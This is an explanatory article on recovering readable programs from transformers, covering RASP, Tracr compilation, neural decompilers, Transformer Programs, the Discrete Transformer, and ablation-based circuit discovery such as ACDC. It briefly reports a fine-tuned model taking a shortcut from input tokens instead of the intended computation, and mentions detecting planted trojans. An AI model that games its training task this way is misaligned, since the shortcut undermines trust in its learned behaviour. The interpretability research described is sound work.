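# Recovering programs from trained transformers by ablation and sparsification

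## What a transformer computes and what a program for it looks like

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and, at each position, scores every symbol that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Engineers write the code for the network's layout, but an optimizer sets its weights, the numbers that fill that layout, by adjusting them step by step until the network's predictions fit a set of training examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. On a simple task, such as reversing a string or finding its most frequent letter, that procedure may still be a short algorithm. Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal workings of neural networks) try to recover it as readable code. They usually remove the parts of the network that do not affect its output and rewrite the rest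 as a program.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. This section describes the forward pass of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI released in 2019. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) uses the same design for the small models it translates into programs.

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single letters or numbers in a small experimental one. The network stores two tables of vectors (lists of numbers). One has a token embedding for each token in the vocabulary, and the other has a position embedding for each position. For the token at position 5, the network looks up that token's embedding and the embedding for position 5, and adds them. All these vectors have the same length, called the model's dimension, which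 is 16, 64 or 256 in the models of Huang and colleagues and up to tens of thousands in large language models.

The sum of the embeddings is the first value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps at each position. Every later part of the network computes something from the current total and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and what the layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds the negative. The stream's value at any depth is therefore exactly the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all earlier parts.

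A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention block contains several attention heads, and these are the only parts that move information from one position to another. The output of one head at position $i$ is

$$
\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,V y_j,\qquad 
a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((Qy_i)^\top (Ky_j)\big)}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp\big((Qy_i)^\top (Ky_{j'})\big)}
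$$

Here $y_i$ is the residual stream at the position that receives information and $y_j$ the stream at a position that supplies it. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of trained weights, different for each head. $Qy_i$ is the query and $Ky_j$ the key, and their dot product is a score that is high when the two vectors point the same way. The fraction, called the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. If a head has three positions to choose from and their scores are 2, 0 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The condition $j\le i$ means that a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions, as it must in a model that predicts the next token. (Implementations also divide the score by a constant, which one can fold into $Q$, and split $V$ into two matrices.)

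In this formula, $Q$ and $K$ determine where the head reads, and $V$ independently determines what it copies from there and in what form. For example, one head might read from the preceding position, whatever token is there, and copy the token's identity, while another might read from earlier occurrences of the current token and copy their positions. The heads of a layer run in parallel, and the network adds their outputs to the stream.

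The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream at that position by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, whose entries are called neurons. It applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. With enough neurons, an MLP can approximate practically any function of a single vector, so it suits operations such as taking a reciprocal or testing whether a number exceeds a threshold.

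Before each attention block and each MLP stands a layer normalization, which keeps the numbers in a stable range:

$$
\text{LayerNorm}(x)=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta
$$

Layer normalization subtracts from the vector $x$ the mean of its entries, $\bar{x}$, divides by their standard deviation (with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero), then scales and shifts the result by trained values $\gamma$ and $\beta$. An analyst can absorb the subtraction, the scaling and the shift into the neighbouring matrices. The division is harder to handle because the standard deviation depends on every entry of $x$.

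After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to produce a score for each token, called a logit. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the token with the highest logit.

### Why nobody can simply read the weights

Unlike a variable in a program, a single coordinate of the residual stream need not have a meaning. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation $R^\top$. The two rotations cancel, so the model behaves exactly as before even though its weights have changed. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, states that this is exact when the model uses RMSNorm, which normalizes without subtracting the mean, and the same $R$ is applied to the embeddings, all the layers and the output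 matrix.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model of that kind and found that random rotations changed its loss (the average prediction error, about 3.02) by less than a change of random seed would. But in an ordinary model with 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with extreme values, which should not happen if all directions are alike. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual optimizer, because it rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if a network's weights are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. Training therefore does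 treat particular coordinates differently. This seems to be a side effect, though, since models that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained with a different random rotation at every read and write did just as well. An extreme value also does not show what its coordinate is for.

Comparing separate training runs shows how arbitrary the coordinates are in practice. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, that differed only in their random seed. He fitted a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recurring directions, to one copy and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second copy's activations less accurately than always guessing their average would. A single rotation between the copies, fitted on one batch of data, raised the reconstruction score to within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on its own model,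 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In his tests, the rotations between copies were indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. Nobody has repeated the comparison on models of 10 billion weights or more.

Arbitrary coordinates alone would be a mild obstacle, because they cancel in products. Let $E$ be the matrix of token embeddings. A rotation $R$ turns $E$ into $RE$ and $U$ into $UR^\top$, but their product $UR^\top RE$ is still $UE$. This product is a table with a row and a column for every token, and each entry measures how strongly the presence of one token raises the logit of another by the direct path. The table is readable even though $U$ and $E$ are not. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues built much of their framework on such products, including $E^\top Q^\top K E$, which gives a token-by-token table of attention scores for each head.

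A second obstacle, superposition, is harder to remove. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is a closing bracket", and interpretability researchers usually take it to correspond to a direction in the stream. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored additional ones in overlapping directions. An active feature then produces a faint signal in its neighbours, but rarely active features seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear step can filter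 out the faint signals.

A high-dimensional space can hold many more feature directions than it has dimensions, with little overlap between them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use the geometric result that among many more than $m$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is only about 0.03 for a thousand dimensions. They also point out that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens cannot each have their own dimension, and they report strong superposition in four families of open models. The case is less direct for abstract features, which nobody can list in advance, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition among the field's core hypotheses. To the extent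 that superposition holds, no choice of coordinates gives every feature its own axis, so an analyst cannot label each axis with a single variable name.

### Ablation and circuits

The weights are hard to interpret directly, so researchers experiment on the network. In an ablation, they replace the output of one part of the model, such as an attention head, with something uninformative, like its average over many inputs, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If the predictions stay the same, the model can do without that part on those inputs. The choice of replacement affects the result. Recent methods train a mask to select which parts to keep, considering all of them together instead of testing them one at a time.

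To organize such experiments, researchers represent the network as a computational graph. Its nodes are the embeddings, attention heads, MLPs and output, and each edge carries one node's output to another's input. Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can remove a single edge by subtracting the earlier node's output from the later node's input, leaving the other contributions unchanged. A circuit is a small subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when everything outside it is ablated.

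Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe interpretation as two stages: isolating the relevant subgraph, then attaching an algorithm to it. The second stage usually takes much manual effort, because a circuit shows which parts matter and how they connect, but not what operation each part performs. Huang and colleagues add that a circuit often fits only one input length or one sentence template. In a model that copies strings, for example, the next token could depend on any earlier position, so a circuit drawn position by position would connect the output to all of them. A program can cover every position and length with one line: find where the current token occurred earlier, and output the token that followed it.

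### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a language for such programs called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose restrictions copy those of the transformer. Recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads its input one token at a time, already had an abstract counterpart in finite-state machines. Researchers used these machines to reason about the networks and to extract readable models from them, but transformers had nothing comparable before RASP.

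A RASP program handles only sequences the same length as the input and square tables with a row and a column for each position. It starts with `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds 0, 1, 2 and so on. It builds everything else from these sequences using three kinds of operation.

Per-position operations change each entry of a sequence independently of the others. Examples include adding 1 to `indices` and testing whether each token is a bracket.

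`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and fills a table, the selector, with true or false for every pair of positions. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "key is less than query", the first row selects only the first position, the second selects the first two, and the third selects all three.

`aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence of values and averages the selected values for each row. Given the selector just described and the values 10, 20, 30, it returns 10, 15, 20. When a row selects a single position, `aggregate` returns the value at that position unchanged, so a program can move letters as well as numbers.

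The function `selector_width` counts how many positions each row of a selector selects. If the selector pairs equal tokens, the counts form a histogram, which for "hello" is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Weiss and colleagues derive `selector_width` from the operations above, so it is a convenience that doesn't let programs compute anything new.

RASP's constructs correspond closely to parts of a transformer. `tokens` and `indices` are the token and position embeddings. A selector is an attention pattern that gives the chosen positions equal high scores and the others strongly negative ones. `aggregate` is the head's averaging step, and the MLPs perform the per-position operations. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Tracing which results depend on which shows how large a transformer a program needs, because each aggregation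 needs a head in a later layer than its inputs.

The original RASP simplifies attention by giving all selected positions equal weight when it averages them, whereas softmax attention can weight them unevenly. D-RASP, the dialect that Huang and colleagues designed for trained models, restores the softmax. Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP for encoders, transformers in which each position can attend to the whole input. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a causal version, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, for models that predict the next token.

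### Reversing a string

The program for reversal has three lines:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "star", `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3. The program also needs the length of the input, which is not available at any single position, so it computes the length with one round of attention. It marks the first position with 1 and the others with 0, then averages these values over the whole sequence at every position. The result is 0.25 everywhere, and its reciprocal is the length, 4. The first line then gives `opp_index` as 3, 2, 1, 0, the index of each position's mirror image.

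The second line compares every index with every mirrored index and selects the pairs in which the two are equal. In the table below, each row is a position that receives a letter, and each column is a position that can supply one.

| Position | 0 (s) | 1 (t) | 2 (a) | 3 (r) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | F | F | **T** | r |
| 1 | F | F | **T** | F | a |
| 2 | F | **T** | F | F | t |
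| 3 | **T** | F | F | F | s |

Every row has a single T, so `aggregate` copies one letter to each position, and the output is "rats". *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) assigns each step of the same program to a part of the network. The first layer's attention head computes the average, that layer's MLP takes the reciprocal and does the subtraction, and the second layer's head applies `flip`, so two layers with one head each are enough.

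Weiss and colleagues tested the prediction by training transformers to reverse strings. The best model of the predicted size reached 99.99% accuracy, while one-layer models averaged 23.1%. They then compared a trained two-layer model's attention patterns with the program. The second head matched `flip`. The first favoured the last position, whereas the program needs even attention to compute length, so the model appears to have found the length in some other way. The trained models differed more from the program on sorting. The RASP program needs two layers, yet one-layer models averaged 99.0% accuracy, and 99.9% with twice as many heads. Their attention was nearly uniform, which suggests that they counted how often each symbol occurred and worked out the sorted order from the counts, a shortcut that works when the alphabet is small.

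Training can also push a model towards a given program. With an added penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's, models trained on sorting and two other tasks reached more than 99% accuracy, and their attention patterns were close to the program's. This is good evidence that real transformers can implement the programs, but weak evidence about what training produces without the penalty. Comparing attention patterns by eye also doesn't check what the MLPs compute.

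Accuracy on a task also cannot establish which program a model runs. Sun and Toneva wrote six different RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva hard-coded all six as transformers and made 100 variants of each. All 600 models scored above 96%, so their answers alone would give little basis for telling the programs apart. A RASP program proves that a transformer could solve a task in a certain way, but as Huang and colleagues point out, a trained transformer may not solve it that way, or in any way a person could read. Finding out requires working back from the trained weights to a program.

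## Compiled transformers and transformers trained to be readable, 2023 to 2026

Ordinary training leaves a transformer's variables tangled together because nothing in it rewards keeping them separate. From 2023, several groups found ways to avoid this problem. Some wrote a program and then calculated weights that carry it out. Others trained transformers by gradient descent but restricted the architecture so that they could convert any solution into code.

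### Compiling programs into weights

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. They wanted models whose algorithm is known in advance, so that researchers could check whether an interpretability tool finds it. Their main example, `frac_prevs`, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

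Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node for each operation. It then lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed. Next, it translates the operations one by one into MLPs and attention heads, following the correspondence RASP was built on. Finally, it assigns these parts to layers, so that each part comes after those it depends on, and fills in the weight matrices.

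Each variable has its own coordinates in the residual stream, which no other variable uses in any layer. A categorical variable, such as the current token, has one coordinate per possible value, with a 1 in the coordinate for the actual value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable has one coordinate, which holds its value. The residual stream of the `frac_prevs` model has 14 coordinates, 12 of which hold the input, including a constant 1 and a marker for the start of the sequence. An MLP reads the token coordinates and writes a 1 into the thirteenth, `is_x`, wherever the token is "x". An attention head then averages `is_x` over the current and earlier positions and writes the result into the fourteenth.

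This layout removes the obstacles that make ordinary weights hard to read. Every coordinate has a name, so a nonzero entry in a matrix shows which variable a part reads or writes. Variables never share a direction, so there is no superposition. An MLP that works on categorical variables is a lookup table, and the product of a head's query and key matrices tabulates the condition in `select`. An analyst could therefore write a fixed procedure to turn the weights back into RASP. Baker (2023) pointed out in *Inverse Tracr* that such a procedure would work only on models compiled by Tracr.

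The compiled models also differ from ordinary ones in having no layer normalization, and Tracr cannot compile a selector that combines two conditions with "and" or "or". Lindner and colleagues still compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, after rewriting a few. They recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar for an interpretability tool, because nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

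### Training networks to reverse the compiler

Tracr can produce many matched pairs of programs and weights, which makes it possible to train a meta-model (a network that takes another network's weights as input) to translate weights into programs. For a master's thesis at Cambridge, Baker generated about 900,000 random RASP programs of up to 15 operations, compiled them, and trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to predict each program from its compiled weights. On programs outside the training set, the meta-model predicted 73% of tokens correctly but only 0.4% of whole programs. It most often missed per-position operations, because Tracr merges MLPs that can run in parallel, which obscures how many operations went into the merged matrix.

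Baker then introduced trained weights in two steps. For the "compressed" models, he kept Tracr's attention heads and MLPs but trained a matrix that reduced the residual stream to half as many coordinates. For the "natural" models, he trained every weight from a random start, with a loss that pushed each block's output towards that of the corresponding block in a compiled model.

| Weights | Models in the data set | Tokens correct | Programs more than 70% correct | Programs entirely correct |
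|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 58.4% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60.2% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

The data sets shrank from row to row because each trained model took minutes of computing time, and Baker used a smaller meta-model for the last two rows. Some of the decline may therefore come from these changes rather than from the weights. Baker considered 60% impressive for models trained from scratch. However, about 89% of the predictions for natural models were more than half right and only 8.4% were more than 70% right, so the meta-model may have relied largely on what random programs have in common. The natural models were also more constrained than ordinary models, since each block had to imitate a compiled block.

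Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, did much better on compiled weights. They generated about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines and adapted the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, to translate weight matrices into code. When the decompiler wrote 1,000 new programs from start to finish, 26% of its outputs matched the original exactly and 73% computed the same function. When they supplied the correct beginning of the program at every step, exact matches rose to 30%, but the share that computed the same function fell to 41%. Their abstract combines the exact-match figure from the second test (over 30%) with the equivalence figure from the first (over 70%), but the decompiler did not reach both in the same test.

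Shorter programs probably explain part of the improvement over Baker's results. Baker's meta-model also predicted all the lines at once, so it could not base each line on the ones before it, and he suggested changing this in future work. However, computing the same function is a weaker achievement than recovering the program. In a sample of 10,000 of Thurnherr and Riesen's programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% were exact duplicates. According to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco (one of Baker's supervisors) and colleagues also trained meta-models to generate RASP code from Tracr models, and others to detect trojans (hidden, deliberately planted behaviours) in image models.

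These results are weak evidence about ordinary models because compiled weights look so different. Thurnherr and Riesen describe compiled weights as very sparse and weights produced by gradient descent as dense and unstructured. Tracr also builds its blocks from a fixed library, so a decompiler can succeed by learning to recognize that library. Even a small amount of training can change the patterns a decompiler would need to recognize. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting model by training a single matrix and freezing all the other weights, with a penalty for any change in the layers' outputs. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The original stored each token's target position using a separate coordinate for every possible value,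 whereas the compressed model stored it as a number along one dimension, so the source program no longer described exactly what the model did.

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has about a thousand times as many weights as the models it decompiles, and they warn that it could never handle large models at that ratio. They also don't consider its output readable, because a person may need several minutes to work out what even 5 to 12 lines of RASP compute.

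Researchers can have both a known algorithm and realistic weights, at least in models made for testing interpretability tools. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to follow circuits taken from Tracr programs while keeping their weights similar to those of ordinarily trained models. Recovering a compact program from a transformer that nobody had prepared in advance was still an open problem when Huang and colleagues addressed it in 2026.

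### Language models as readers of weights

By late 2026, researchers were also giving large language models the weights of other transformers. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, an open language model with about 3 billion weights, to simulate small transformers from their weights. They generated a new target model for every training step so that Qwen could not memorize a fixed set. At one stage, Qwen learned a shortcut, taking a value straight from the input tokens without using the weight matrices. After the researchers split the computation into steps and used ordinary code for those that involve no weights, Qwen reached 99.0% accuracy on transformers it had not seen. They concluded that the difficulty lies in putting the steps together, not in reading the weights. This method gives a target model's outputs but does not produce a program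 that explains them.

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues found in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could name the game a small network had been trained to play when given only the network's weights. In the same month, Ahmed (2026) tested whether such answers come from following the computation or from recognizing a familiar type of network, in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave all the weights as text to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools.

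Claude was good at local arithmetic. When Ahmed stopped training a network after three updates, Claude inferred that there had been about three. It also recognized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs in ten classes, and noticed that their outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs to move the vehicles, Claude found the vehicle group in its new positions but named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

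Ahmed concluded that Claude combined arithmetic on the first and last layers with memories of famous data sets. He ran most conditions only once and never asked Claude to calculate a network's output for a given input, which would have been a more direct test. It may also be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights by hand within one reply. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Ahmed's networks were not transformers and the prompts in the game experiment had explained what each input channel meant. His renumbering test still shows that a correct description of a network is weak evidence that the reader traced its weights.

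### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a modified transformer that software could convert into readable code after it was trained on examples. Tracr takes the opposite approach, starting with a program that a person has written.

In their design, each head or MLP appends its output to the residual stream as a separate variable instead of adding it to a shared sum, so nothing written earlier changes and no two variables overlap. Each one reads only a few of these variables, and training determines which. Attention is hard, meaning that each position copies a value from one other position instead of blending values from many. Because the variables take a limited number of values, an analyst can tabulate what each head or MLP does for every possible input and write the table as code.

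Choices such as which variable to read are awkward for gradient descent, which works by making small adjustments. A model cannot switch slightly from one variable to another. Friedman and colleagues used a standard workaround called the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the choice with a set of weights:

$$
p_k=\frac{\exp\big((w_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big((w_m+g_m)/\tau\big)}
$$

Here $w_k$ is the trained score of option $k$, $g_k$ is random noise that makes the model try different options, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose three options have noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model reads a mixture of all three and the optimizer can adjust each score. At a temperature of 0.1 the first option has a weight above 0.9999. Lowering the temperature during training therefore turns the mixture into a nearly discrete choice, and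 after training the conversion keeps only the top option.

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on an in-context learning task, where the model has to pick up a pattern from its input. They also trained them on algorithmic problems, such as sorting and recognizing balanced brackets, and on two language tasks, finding names in text and classifying texts. They reported that the programs performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size.

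Discrete choices remain difficult to train, however. According to *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the Gumbel-softmax often gets stuck in poor solutions and leaves small weights on options that should have none. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) addresses this by blending the Gumbel-softmax with sparsemax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, sparsemax returns weights of 1, 0 and 0 even at a temperature of 1. Training begins with the Gumbel-softmax, which favours exploration, and shifts gradually to sparsemax as the temperature falls, so that the model's choices are settled by the end.

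### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduces the Discrete Transformer, which works with decimal numbers and produces algebraic formulas, whereas Transformer Programs work mostly with categories or small sets of numbers. Its residual stream is a growing list of numbers. Attention heads only move numbers between positions, and small MLPs, which normally take two numbers and return one, do all the arithmetic except a final weighted sum. The blend of Gumbel-softmax and sparsemax selects which numbers to read, with a temperature that falls from 10 to 0.1 during training. In the training runs that Zhang and colleagues tracked, the prediction error dropped somewhat before the selections settled.

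They then worked out separately what each part of the trained model does. For each attention head, they tested two hypotheses on a set of inputs: that the head reads from a fixed distance back, such as the preceding position, and that it picks the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. A few heads fitted neither description, but the rest of the network did not use their outputs.

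For each small MLP, Zhang and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs and ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. The search program, PySR, keeps a population of candidate formulas and repeatedly varies and selects them. The search is practical only because each MLP has few inputs. To assemble the program, they started from the final weighted sum, dropped the terms with negligible weights, and replaced each remaining variable with its formula until only input tokens were left.

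One of their tasks is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Let $a$ be the current bit and $b$ the previous one. In the trained model, two heads both fetched $b$, and the useful MLP had the formula

$$
v = 3.57\,(a-0.41)(b-0.41)-0.61
$$

The output was $-0.56v+0.17a+0.17b$, after adding the contributions of the two identical heads. Multiplying this out gives approximately

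$$
0.99a+0.99b-2.00ab+0.01
$$

Apart from small rounding errors, this is $a+b-2ab$, an exact formula for the task. The extracted code gives about 0.01 for the bits 0 and 0, 0.995 when exactly one bit is 1, and −0.01 for 1 and 1, so rounding gives the right answer in every case. The original numbers look arbitrary because training didn't favor simpler ones, and the algorithm can be seen only after simplifying the code.

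Zhang and colleagues compared their results with those of MIPS, a method that Michaud and colleagues introduced in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). MIPS extracts code from a trained recurrent neural network by converting the network's internal state into integers and then searching for formulas that describe how the state changes. On 24 integer tasks, MIPS produced a perfect program for 21 and the Discrete Transformer for 20. Neither produced a perfect program for dividing by 3, a physics task about magnetism or checking balanced brackets, where the Discrete Transformer's programs scored 67%, 2% and 98%. Its program for adding binary numbers scored 99%, compared with 100% for MIPS. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with decimal numbers, such as a moving average and a damped oscillation, to which MIPS does not apply.

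The comparison favours tasks that suit the method. Zhang and colleagues used most of the integer tasks from the MIPS benchmark but left out those whose rules PySR's basic operators cannot express, such as recognizing palindromes. Sequences had length 10 unless stated otherwise. On tasks that require tracking a running state, such as the parity of the bits so far, the model could also see the earlier outputs. For parity, it then only had to combine the previous answer with the new bit, which is much easier than computing the parity of a long string from the bits alone.

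### What the constraints cost

The restrictions that make these models readable also limit what they can compute. A small Discrete Transformer with two inputs per MLP failed to learn the parity of the last three bits, but succeeded when Zhang and colleagues allowed three inputs. Allowing four made the formula search harder and the extracted programs for two other tasks less accurate. The designer therefore has to guess in advance how complicated the operations will be.

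Hard attention has a similar drawback. An ordinary head can average a hundred values in one step, as the `frac_prevs` model does, but a hard-attention head copies only one value at a time. Zhang and colleagues had to restore soft attention to extract a program for the running mean. With their default design, a task that draws on many positions may need more layers as the input grows. They tested only small models and left larger models and more complicated programs to future work.

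Extra capacity also produces longer code, since several heads may learn the same operation. In a four-layer model, the program for adding the last two numbers was 78 lines long. A mild penalty on the final weights reduced it to 22 lines without much loss of accuracy.

The constraints can determine which algorithm a model learns. In a task that simulates a spring, the model usually computes each output $y_t$ from the input $x_t$ and its two previous outputs, as $y_t=y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t$. When Zhang and colleagues hid those two outputs, the model learned an equivalent rule, $y_t=-y_{t-3}+x_t+x_{t-1}$. When they removed the MLPs from a model that normally found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic, it selected the number with an attention head instead. This control helps a scientist who wants a particular kind of formula, but it makes the extracted code poor evidence of what an unrestricted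 transformer would learn from the same data. Looser restrictions, such as forcing most of an otherwise ordinary model's weights to zero, must also be in place during training. None of these methods can recover the program of a model already trained without them; they can only train a readable replacement, which may solve the task differently.

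## Finding sparse graphs by ablation and trained masks, 2023 to 2025

Researchers studying a transformer trained in the ordinary way have to keep its weights fixed and work out which parts a task depends on. Between 2023 and 2025 they automated much of this work. The new methods take a model and a set of example inputs, and return a circuit. They differ in what they substitute for the parts they remove and in how they search for the circuit.

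### The component graph

Researchers test most of these methods on GPT-2 small, the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, which makes 158 nodes in the computational graph when the input embeddings and the output are included.

Each node has an edge to every node later in the computation. Edges can span many layers, because the residual stream carries every earlier output forward. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no edges between them, but that layer's MLP receives all their outputs. A head takes separate inputs from the stream for its queries, keys and values, so each earlier node has three edges to it. Removing only the query edge changes which positions the head attends to, but not what it can copy from each position.

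In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Of these, 28,512 connect heads to heads, with three edges for each of the 144 pairs of heads in each of the 66 pairs of layers. Another 3,744 connect heads with MLPs or the embeddings, 78 connect the embeddings and MLPs to one another, and 157 lead to the output.

### What to put in place of a removed part

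When an edge into a node is removed, some value must replace the one it carried. Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which the replacement can harm the predictions: deletion, which removes information that the network needed, and what they call spoofing, which inserts false information. Suppose a classifier has to tell two inputs apart and relies entirely on one component. If that component's information is removed, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier predicts the wrong label with certainty. The second result is far worse, but the extra damage does not mean that the component is more important.

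Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It can mislead because zero is rarely a neutral value in a trained network. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may come to depend on that vector, so removing it can ruin the predictions even though the head conveys nothing about the input.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over the task's inputs, so ablating a component that always writes the same vector changes nothing. But the average of meaningful values may not be meaningful. If a component writes 1 and −1 equally often and the next step squares the number, the result is always 1. Inserting the average, 0, changes the result to 0, so the component seems to carry information that matters. The average also preserves whatever all the inputs have in common, so a component that supplies this shared information can look unnecessary.

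Counterfactual ablation takes the value from a paired input that differs only in the detail under study. For the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 17, the paired prompt has 1501 in place of 1517. Most tokens match, so the inserted values fit in well with the rest of the computation. However, information that the two prompts share still flows through the "removed" edges. Here both prompts place the start of the war in the sixteenth century, so a circuit could omit the parts that recognize the century. The method also requires someone to design suitable pairs for each task. (Resample ablation takes the value from a random input instead, which needs no design but causes more spoofing.)

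Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's own proposal, inserts the constant that does the least damage:

$$
a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)
$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction for input $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its prediction when the component outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. There is no formula for $a^*$, so the method starts from the average and improves it by gradient descent. Because a constant carries no information about the input, any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

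They measured this on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage that the older methods measured on this task therefore came from an unsuitable replacement.

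A trained constant can mislead in the opposite direction, since it might steer the model towards the right behaviour and make a poor circuit look good. Li and Janson checked this with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges, which had a loss of 2.72 under optimal ablation and 4.53 under mean ablation, so the constants did help. But circuits of that size found by search had a loss of only 0.18 under optimal ablation, so the constants could not produce the behaviour by themselves. An optimal constant, like a mean, can also hide a component that does the same thing on every input.

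### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Researchers found the first circuits by hand, through long series of ablations. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts at the output and works backwards through the graph. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing each edge's value with its value on a counterfactual input and running the model. It then compares the predictions with the full model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes it permanently before testing the next.

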